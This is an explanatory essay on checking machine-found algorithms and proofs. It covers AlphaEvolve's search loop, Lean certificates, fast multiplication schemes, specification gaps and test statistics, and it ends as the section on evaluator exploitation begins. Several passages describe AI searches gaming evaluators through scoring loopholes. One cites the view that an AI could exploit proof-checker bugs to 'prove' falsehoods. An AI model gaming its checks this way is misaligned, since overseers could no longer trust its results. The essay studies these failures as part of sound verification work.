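# Verifying that a machine-found algorithm is correct versus understanding why it works

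## How machines find algorithms and how people check them

An algorithm is an exact procedure for turning an input into an output, such as long multiplication or the routine a phone uses to sort contacts. For most of the history of computing, people designed algorithms step by step and could usually say why each step was there. A *machine-found algorithm* is one that an automated search or an AI model produced, without a person designing it step by step. Some of these algorithms beat the best methods that people had found in decades of work.

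Someone can check that a machine-found algorithm is correct without learning why it works. Understanding why is a separate task, which involves working out which part of the algorithm's structure produces the correct result and under what conditions it would stop doing so.

### The search loop

Many machine-found algorithms come from a simple loop of writing and scoring programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system tried on 67 mathematical problems. A person first supplies a few simple starting programs and writes an *evaluator*, a program that runs each candidate and scores it. A large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) then reads some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions. The evaluator runs and scores these, and the high scorers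 become the material for the next round. The cycle repeats, often for thousands of calls to the model, without anyone having to read the candidates.

Suppose the aim is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no triangles and no rings of four. The score is the number of links minus a penalty for every triangle or ring of four. An older kind of search would add or remove one link at a time and keep each change that raised the score. AlphaEvolve instead varies a program that generates the network, on the assumption that good mathematical objects often have short descriptions in code. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, the programs are search methods. Each runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. These evolved programs are hard to interpret, although people can still study the objects they find.

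People shape the results of these automated searches. On one problem, AlphaEvolve reached the best known size of construction only after the researchers had told it that this size was possible. The evaluator matters at least as much, because the loop selects only for the score. Georgiev and colleagues saw candidates exploit loopholes in the evaluator. If an evaluator checks that a function stays positive by testing separate points, a function that dips below zero between those points can still pass.

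In most systems, a fixed algorithm written by people selects which past candidates the language model sees. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets the model make that selection too, using a database of every earlier attempt. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that must predict why a change should help before trying it. That agent reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model, while FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, went through 2,000,000 programs for a single instance of one problem. The problems were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they do suggest that a search guided by scores alone can get far but takes many trials.

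### Algorithms that arrive with a proof

The leading systems of 2026 often reason about a problem at length instead, as a mathematician does on paper, and write an algorithm together with an argument that it is correct and a bound on its running time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), for example, presents a method that an internal Claude model found, with no human input, for a famous problem in logic. A search loop would have struggled to recognise such a result, because an evaluator can time a program on inputs of a given size, but a claim about how the time grows over all sizes needs a proof.

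*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system of this type called Algorithmist. Some of its agents develop the algorithm and its proof, others turn the proof into code, and a panel of reviewing agents looks for gaps in the argument and places where the code doesn't match the proof. The system once found a flaw in a published proof about releasing private data, which it demonstrated using a three-item counterexample. But Algorithmist writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and Kulkarni notes that both human and machine reviewers can miss errors in such proofs.

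A *proof assistant* removes most of that doubt. It is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It either accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of a set of Lean-checked results from OpenAI.

The two approaches can also be combined. AlphaEvolve found a new family of small sets that contain a line in every direction in a finite version of space. A second AI system proved that the construction works, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The proof for the four-dimensional version was too hard for the third system to translate, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand.

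### Specification, verification and understanding

All checking starts from a *specification*, an exact statement of what an algorithm must do on every allowed input. For sorting, the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that an algorithm meets its specification on every allowed input. *Empirical verification* is evidence from tests on a sample of inputs, tasks or training runs, and it does not prove what happens outside the sample.

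*Explanatory understanding* means knowing which features of a solution make it work, well enough to predict where it fails and how it extends. The definition requires prediction because a person can feel that an algorithm makes sense and be wrong, but others can test that person's predictions about what will happen when the problem changes. Kulkarni points out that people can sometimes certify the quality of a result from a search like AlphaEvolve's without any readable proof of why the construction works.

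### Three multiplications instead of four

A small example shows how far apart a check and an explanation can be. A complex number has the form a + bi, where a and b are ordinary real numbers and i² = −1. The usual way to multiply two of them is

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i,

which takes four multiplications of real numbers: ac, bd, ad and bc. Multiplying long numbers costs a computer much more than adding them, so it is worth saving even one. The following scheme needs three:

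k₁ = c(a + b), k₂ = a(d − c), k₃ = b(c + d)

The real part of the answer is k₁ − k₃ and the imaginary part is k₁ + k₂. For (1 + 2i)(3 + 4i) the three products are 9, 1 and 14, and the answer is −5 + 10i. To see that the scheme is always right, expand the brackets:

k₁ − k₃ = (ac + bc) − (bc + bd) = ac − bd

k₁ + k₂ = (ac + bc) + (ad − ac) = ad + bc

These two lines hold for all real numbers, so they prove the method correct. But a reader who follows them may still wonder where a product like a(d − c) came from, whether two multiplications would be enough, and whether the trick has other uses.

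The answers come from polynomials. Write x in place of i, and the product becomes

(a + bx)(c + dx) = ac + (ad + bc)x + bdx².

This expression is a polynomial of degree two with three coefficients, so three values determine it. Its value is ac at x = 0 and (a + b)(c + d) at x = 1. The coefficient of x², which mathematicians treat as the value "at infinity", is bd. Each value takes one multiplication, so three multiplications suffice. The middle coefficient is then (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, and putting i back in place of x gives the complex product.

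The scheme with k₁, k₂ and k₃ is the same method, applied after multiplying c + di by 1 + i, which takes only additions and gives (c − d) + (c + d)i. Evaluating (a + bx)((c − d) + (c + d)x) at the same three places gives a(c − d), 2c(a + b) and b(c + d), which equal −k₂, 2k₁ and k₃. Dividing the resulting complex product by 1 + i undoes the first multiplication and gives k₁ − k₃ as the real part and k₁ + k₂ as the imaginary part.

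Two multiplications are not enough to compute (a + bi)(c + di), not counting additions and multiplications by fixed constants. If they were, the answer would be a combination of two products, P and Q, each a combination of a and b times a combination of c and d. We can choose a and b, not both zero, to make the first factor of P zero, and c and d, not both zero, to make the second factor of Q zero. Then P and Q are both zero, so the answer is zero too. But the product of two nonzero complex numbers is never zero, so no such P and Q exist.

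We can also use this argument to predict when the result will differ. If we replace i with a symbol j for which j² = 1, nonzero numbers can multiply to zero, as in (1 + j)(1 − j) = 0. This removes the obstacle, and two multiplications are enough: (a + b)(c + d) and (a − b)(c − d). Half their sum and half their difference give the two parts of the answer. The two-line check gives no reason to expect that changing one sign would make a multiplication unnecessary.

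Evaluation at a few points works for much more than complex numbers. With x = 10, 12 × 34 becomes (2 + x)(4 + 3x). The three products are 2 × 4 = 8, 1 × 3 = 3 and (2 + 1)(4 + 3) = 21, the middle coefficient is 21 − 8 − 3 = 10, and the total is 8 + 100 + 300 = 408. Anatoly Karatsuba found this method in 1960. Andrey Kolmogorov had conjectured that the work must grow with the square of the number of digits, and Karatsuba, then a 23-year-old student, disproved this within a week (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*). The saving grows when the method is also applied to the smaller multiplications it produces. For example, 1,234 × 5,678 takes nine single-digit multiplications instead of sixteen. For n-digit numbers, the work grows roughly as n^1.585 instead of n².

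Andrei Toom and Stephen Cook extended the idea. If each number is split into k parts, the product polynomial has 2k − 1 coefficients, and 2k − 1 values determine it. Splitting into three parts therefore takes five multiplications instead of the school method's nine, and the growth falls to about n^1.465. More evaluation points also mean more additions and bookkeeping, so finer splitting is faster only for longer numbers.

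Machine searches such as AlphaTensor's have since found schemes of the same general kind for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), with many more terms. In *What AI math is like*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) works through a machine-found algorithm for multiplying integers, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its running time grows more slowly than n log n, long conjectured to be the limit. He found that it follows the familiar steps of evaluating at many points, multiplying the values and converting back, but uses a new, faster way to do the evaluations. He also calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overheads are so large that it gains nothing at any practical size.

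### Neural networks and their machine-designed parts

Machines now also design parts of AI models, and these parts are harder to check than a rule for multiplication. Most current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called *weights*. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes a neural network as a big function composed of many small ones. A typical small function multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the *activation function*. The curve has to bend, because otherwise the whole network would be a linear formula, which fails on most interesting problems.

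The weights start out random, and *training* adjusts them. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its outputs are (the *loss*), and calculates for each weight how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight were increased slightly. These slopes are the *gradients*. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimizer moves every weight a small step against its gradient. Training repeats the whole process many times.

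A *learning component* is a part of an AI model or of its training, such as an activation function, a layer design, an optimizer or a training rule. People designed most of the components in use, but the search loop can find them too. *Architecture search* is automated search over designs for a network's layers and connections, and related searches produced the activation function Swish and the optimizer Lion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Eureka, in which a language model writes the program that rewards another AI system during training. Eureka keeps a reward program only if training measurably improves.

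The evaluator in these searches trains a network with the candidate component and measures how well the network does. This is a much weaker check than two lines of algebra. Complex multiplication can be specified in one equation, but it is hard to specify exactly what an activation function must do in every network and on every kind of data. The score also covers only a sample of the possible starting weights and conditions of use. Halverson stresses that different random starting weights give different functions, and that no single start is more correct than the others. The component may also face *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions under which people tested it and those in which they use it. For example, a component that did well in small networks may be used in one a thousand times larger. People's knowledge of how the component works is often an *after-the-fact explanation*,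 an account of why a design works that comes only once they know that it does.

Someone must still decide whether to build the component into a model that millions of people may rely on. This decision matters for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because a component can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. Ding and colleagues hold that a machine's discovery is trustworthy precisely when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, determines what counts. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced three machine-made results in October 2026, treats such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the effort to understand them. That effort can wait until after the proof has passed its check if the result is a theorem, but it is less clear that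 it can wait if the result is part of an AI model. Is verifying machine-found components enough for alignment, or must someone also understand why they work before anyone relies on them?

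## What a formal proof of correctness establishes

A formal verification consists of a specification, an algorithm, a proof that the algorithm meets the specification, and a checker that people trust to accept only valid proofs. Let S(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for the input x. The proof must show that, for every allowed input x, the algorithm f finishes and S(x, f(x)) is true. For sorting, S(x, y) means that y is in order and contains the same items as x.

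People often confuse four claims about an algorithm: that its output is correct, that it is fast, that nothing faster exists, and that they know why it works. The three-product scheme for complex numbers needed a separate argument for each, including expanding the brackets to show that it was correct and using polynomials to explain why it works. A proof assistant can check a claim about correctness, speed or optimality if someone has stated and proved it. For the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026, the new result was the bound on running time, since slow but correct methods already existed. "Why it works" is not a statement that the assistant's kernel can accept or reject. A formal proof may contain the reason, but the kernel also accepts proofs by brute expansion.

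### Matrix multiplication as a list of equations

To multiply two matrices, one combines the rows of the first with the columns of the second. If the matrices are 2×2, with entries a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁, a₂₂ and b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁, b₂₂, the entry in row i and column j of the product is

cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ

Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the schoolbook method uses eight. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts that the German mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, and failed because seven are enough:

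p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅
c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄
c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

Other schemes have the same shape. Each product multiplies a combination of a's by a combination of b's, and each output is a combination of the products. Let uᵣ(a) be the coefficient of the entry a in the first factor of product r, vᵣ(b) the coefficient of b in the second factor, and wᵣ(c) the coefficient of product r in the output c. After expanding all the brackets, the term ab appears in c with the coefficient

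Σᵣ uᵣ(a) vᵣ(b) wᵣ(c)

This sum has to be 1 if ab belongs in c and 0 if it does not. With four a's, four b's and four c's, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such equations, and in eight of them the right-hand side is 1. For example, a₁₁b₂₂ does not belong in c₁₂, and in Strassen's scheme p₃ contributes −1 and p₅ contributes +1, which gives 0 as required. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer checks in seconds.

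This check is a full proof, even though it looks like a long series of tests. Two polynomials with the same coefficients agree on every input, so checking the 64 equations proves that the algorithm is correct for all input matrices.

The entries may themselves be matrices, because the expansion never swaps the order of an a and a b. A computer can therefore cut two large matrices into four blocks each, apply Strassen's scheme to the blocks, and treat each of the seven smaller products in the same way. Every doubling of the size n multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8. The total grows as n to the power log₂ 7, which is just under 2.808 (Chan 2020, *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication*), compared with a power of 3 for the schoolbook method. The extra additions change the constant factor but not the power. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω, is the smallest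 power that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins.

### From 7 products to an exponent of 9/4

Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, an equation that requires terms to add up to 0 is also satisfied if they add up to 2. The proof of correctness therefore doesn't cover ordinary numbers, for which the same scheme can fail.

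AlphaEvolve reached 48 products over the complex numbers in 2025. The number alone makes this look less new than it was, because the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd had a method in 1968 that also multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 products. It rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The last two products depend on only one row or one column, so a computer can reuse them. The method therefore uses 48 products: 32 for the sixteen outputs, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. But the identity needs y₂x₂ to equal x₂y₂, which is true of numbers but usually false of blocks, so Winograd's method, unlike Strassen's, can't be applied recursively to blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme meets the stricter specification, which does not require products to commute. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic turned it into a version with rational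 coefficients, which works in any number system that allows division by 2.

Applying a 48-product scheme recursively gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79. That beats Strassen's 2.81, but theorists had already proved much lower exponents by then. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) traces the record through decades of refinements down to 2.371177. OpenAI's internal model then lowered it to below 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October.

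The October proof establishes that algorithms with powers arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it does not construct one. It instead compares abstract numerical measures of multiplication problems. Mathematicians had no procedure to run for a few weeks, until Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass each supplied one before the end of the month. Pass's algorithm is for integers, and its constants are so large that it is useless in practice.

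On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm for matrix multiplication has an exponent below 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough shrinking would take them below it, so no such algorithm can exist.

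A result about the exponent gives little information about any one matrix size. The paper also proves that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices this bound rounds up to 12, so it doesn't rule out algorithms that use far fewer than 48.

### What people have explained

Strassen's scheme was itself unexplained when it appeared. The 64 equations show that it works, but not where the seven products came from. Several people later found derivations. One of the clearest, by Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore in *Designing Strassen's algorithm* (2017), starts from the symmetry of a triangle.

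Let tr(M) be the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix M, and let C be a third matrix made of placeholder symbols. Then tr(ABC) contains each entry of AB once, multiplied by its own symbol, so any formula for tr(ABC) as a sum of products gives a scheme for AB. Now draw three arrows w₁, w₂ and w₃ of length 1 from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. They add up to zero. Also, projecting any vector onto each of the three arrows and adding the results gives 3/2 times that vector. For corners i, j and k, define

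T(i, j, k) = [wᵢ · A(wⱼ − wᵢ)] [wⱼ · B(wₖ − wⱼ)] [wₖ · C(wᵢ − wₖ)]

and add this up over all 27 choices of i, j and k. Multiply out the three differences. Taking the first arrow from each difference gives (27/8) tr(ABC) in total, and taking the second arrow from each gives −(27/8) tr(A) tr(B) tr(C). In every mixed term one of the summed arrows occurs only once, and since the arrows add up to zero, that term vanishes. This leaves

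tr(ABC) = tr(A) tr(B) tr(C) + (8/27) Σ T(i, j, k)

T is zero whenever two of the corners are the same, because one of the differences is then zero. That leaves the six choices with three different corners, and the product of traces brings the total to seven.

The derivation also extends to larger matrices. In n dimensions the triangle becomes a shape with n + 1 corners, and the same steps give n³ − n + 1 products. That is 25 for 3×3 matrices and 61 for 4×4, but a 3×3 scheme with 23 has been known since 1976, and using Strassen's scheme twice gives 49 for 4×4. So triangle symmetry accounts for the 7 products in the 2×2 case, but it doesn't give the best known scheme for larger matrices.

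An explanation of the 9/4 upper bound came within weeks. Pass starts from the task of multiplying one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c₊₁₎, using only c multiplications. These multiply A by the differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁. Shifting the results and adding them cancels everything in the middle and leaves AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎. When c is large enough, these two pieces don't overlap, so AP₁ can be read off and the other products recovered one after another. There is a stretch of zeros between the pieces, and Pass uses it to carry part of one further product, generalising a step in OpenAI's proof. This gives c + 2 outputs from c multiplications, but the inputs are one coefficient longer.

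With inputs of length c/3, the number of outputs grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c and the length by a factor of 1 + 3/c. Repeating the trick and carrying the saving over to all three dimensions of a matrix product gives any power above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For large c the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. This shows where the number comes from and what limits it. Maier notes that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that arguments of this kind cannot go below 9/4, and did so before OpenAI had ruled out all other kinds.

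Nobody appears to have published a derivation of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme comparable to Grochow and Moore's derivation of Strassen's. A good one should predict whether 47 is possible over the complex numbers. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *ResearchEVO* that systems of this type produce code and leave the explaining to people. Some of the scheme's structure is already understood. A suitable change of coordinates turns one correct scheme into another, and Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used such a change to remove the complex numbers, which shows that they were not essential to reaching 48. Strassen's scheme also went years without a good explanation before a person found one. Some people have concluded that no human can explain AlphaEvolve's scheme, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has explained it yet.

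### What a proof still takes on trust

A formal proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, and not that it contain the same items as the input, then a program that always returns an empty list can be proven correct. Real specifications are longer, and their gaps are harder to spot. Symbolic Software (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified cryptography. In Cryspen's response, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) stressed that developers must say exactly what they verify, against which specification and under which assumptions.

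Mathematics has the same gap. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

People usually argue that only the statement needs to be read, and it is often short even when the proof is huge. Maier read the formal statement of the theorem that ω is 9/4 and found it short and clear. It defines what counts as a program, counts each operation as one unit and requires every output to be exactly right. Maier also found that it leaves out division, which the paper's main theorem allows, and that it does not cover the bound for each fixed size. Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. The argument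 works well for matrix multiplication, but it is weaker for ordinary software, where people may never have agreed on what a program should do, and weaker still for parts of AI models, which often have no exact specification to read.

The checker can also be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to "prove" something false. Bugs can also occur outside the kernel. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how unusual inputs to a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the ordinary software that the program runs on. The Ethereum Foundation, describing one of its own verifications, lists what a user must trust, including the specification,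 the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements and their axioms.

People can reduce this risk by repeating the check with different software. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, about 258,000 lines, and ran it through two separately written kernels, which both accepted it. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each kernel. Running the check on several machines similarly guards against random hardware faults. Aaronson wrote in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

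A formal proof can also be impractically long to read. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. Aaronson expects the proof to stand, but he thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which may take years.

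A proof's length alone is a poor sign that people can't understand it, though. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and number theorists have studied it since the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude's translation of it into Lean had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A Lean proof has to spell out every routine step, so a certificate of that size may contain a proof short enough for a book, but it doesn't show which steps matter.

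Checking a proof does not reveal everything that follows from it, as the proof that ω is 9/4 has already shown. One of its intermediate steps implies that circuits made of simple yes-or-no switches must grow faster than the list if they are to test whether all its items are different. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed this result and that two outside mathematicians pointed it out. OpenAI's Lean proof covered only a more specialised type of network, so Go Check Yourself added a Lean proof that extends the bound to ordinary circuits.

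### The dispute over program proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, look for holes, simplify it, connect it to other results and use it in their own work, finding errors along the way. They argued that proofs about programs are too long, dull and detailed for anyone to read or pass on, and that programs change all the time, with even a small change sometimes requiring a new proof. They concluded that formal verification could not give people the confidence in programs that proofs give them in theorems.

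De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were partly wrong. A program proof no longer needs keen readers to be convincing, because a kernel checks dull steps as thoroughly as interesting ones and can check a new version every night. But researchers who simplify a theorem and use it elsewhere also learn why it is true and what else follows from it, and a kernel does not replace that work. Shpilka's exposition, Pass's construction and the discovery of the overlooked circuit bound all came from people doing the kind of work that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

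James Fetzer argued on philosophical grounds, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), that no proof can guarantee what a real machine will do. An algorithm is an abstract object, so we can prove things about it, as we can about triangles, but a running program is a physical process. Its behavior depends on chips, wiring and power, and only observation can establish facts about those. Strassen's scheme is a mild example. It is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers usually round each result to about 16 digits, and with this rounding it can lose more accuracy than the schoolbook method.

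Fetzer's distinction is sound, but it limits formal verification less than he suggested. People who verify software prove a theorem about a model of the machine and state the model as an assumption. If the chip matches the model, the program will behave as proved. Engineers still have to test the chip, but they don't have to repeat the tests for each program that runs on it. Verifiers can also include rounding in the model and prove a bound on the error.

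### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem provides examples of such theorems for everyday software. Verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

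The work started from *fuzzing*, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source code, so each already had small test programs that call some of its functions. Claude proved that the outcome a fuzz test expects holds for all inputs up to a size limit. Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs.

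EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems about 239 fuzz-test programs. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The theorems assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

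The proofs leave out functions that no test program calls, and programs that do several things at once. They cover code compiled for RISC-V chips, but most laptops and servers use other processors, which need different instructions from the compiler. The proofs also don't show that the output is right. A picture library that turned every photo upside down without crashing would meet the specification. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, Claude proved more about one widely used component, showing that the zlib decompression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. That proof was possible only because a written standard already existed to check the code against.

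The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, and probably no one will ever read them. This hardly matters for a guarantee that a program won't crash, because a user needs only the guarantee and its conditions. Where a library had bugs, Claude had to patch them first, so the theorem covers the patched version. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

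## What passing tests establishes

Most software has no exact specification, so people usually judge it by testing. A test runs the algorithm on one input and compares the output with a known answer, or measures how good the output is. If the algorithm does well, this *empirical verification* is evidence that it will also do well on inputs that arise in the same way as the tested ones. The evidence can be strong or almost worthless, depending on how people chose the inputs and how many other algorithms they tried first.

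### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose an algorithm fails on an unknown fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent tests without a failure, we can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests this is 0.1%. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, a run of 3,000 tests would finish without a failure at most about 5% of the time.

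The upper bound on an algorithm's failure rate falls slowly as it passes more tests. Lowering the bound to one in a million, at 95% confidence, takes about three million tests without a failure. Even a low failure rate matters in a heavily used routine, since one that runs a billion times a day and fails 0.1% of the time fails a million times a day.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose testers cut 30 photographs into 100 pieces each and run an image program on all 3,000 pieces. If pieces of the same photograph tend to pass or fail together, the run provides little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%.

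Distribution shift also weakens the bound. If failing inputs are up to 50 times as common in use as in testing, a bound of 0.1% becomes 5%. If some inputs in use could never have come up in testing, there is no bound.

Passing tests gives even less assurance against an attacker. Random testing will almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one input in a trillion, but an attacker who knows of one failing input can send it every time. Fuzzing missed bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries, and an attacker would have needed only one of them.

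### The winner of a search looks better than it is

The 3/n bound applies to a single algorithm chosen before testing, but a search tests many. If 1,000 candidates each fail on 0.2% of inputs, each has about a 0.25% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so two or three of them will probably pass. The search will then return one of these, although its failure rate is twice the 0.1% limit that 3/n gives. To keep the chance that *any* of 1,000 bad candidates passes to at most 5%, we can replace 3/n with about 10/n, which is 0.33% for 3,000 tests.

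Scores have the same problem. Suppose a search trains a network with each of 1,000 equally good activation functions and keeps the function with the highest test score. Suppose also that the random starting weights shift each score with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 0.65 points too high, entirely by chance. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse* or *optimizer's curse*.

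Real candidates usually differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula to this case. If true quality has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores 3.24 × √(s² + e²) above the average, and a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. With s and e both at 0.2, the winner scores 0.92 points above average but is really only 0.46 points better.

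The inflation can be much larger when the test set is small. Hu and Tang had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They scored the final instructions on 600 questions that the search had never used. The search's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When they started from instructions that were already good and used 16 questions, the search's scores rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0 points.

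### Fresh tests and their limits

The usual remedy is to score the winner again on tests that weren't used to choose it. Its good luck does not carry over, so the new score is right on average, but any single new score can still be inaccurate. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh questions removed the average bias but left a typical error of about 6 points, as large as many of the gains people want to measure.

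A test set also stops being fresh once its results influence the search. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves a bound on how quickly this happens. Suppose the search learns after each round only whether the new candidate beat the old one. There are two possible answers per round, so after ten rounds the search could have reached any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates, which is much like picking the best of a thousand. In this case, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the final score is accurate to within a tenth of its range if there are about 530 test cases. The searches Gallego studied used about three test cases and received detailed measurements, for which the same bound requires about 67,000 cases.

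Outsiders often can't tell how much selection went into a published result. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### How a search exploits its evaluator

Testing on new inputs doesn't help if the evaluator is faulty, because a candidate that passed thanks to the fault will usually pass again. A search keeps whatever raises the score, and exploiting a fault in the evaluator is often easier than solving the problem.

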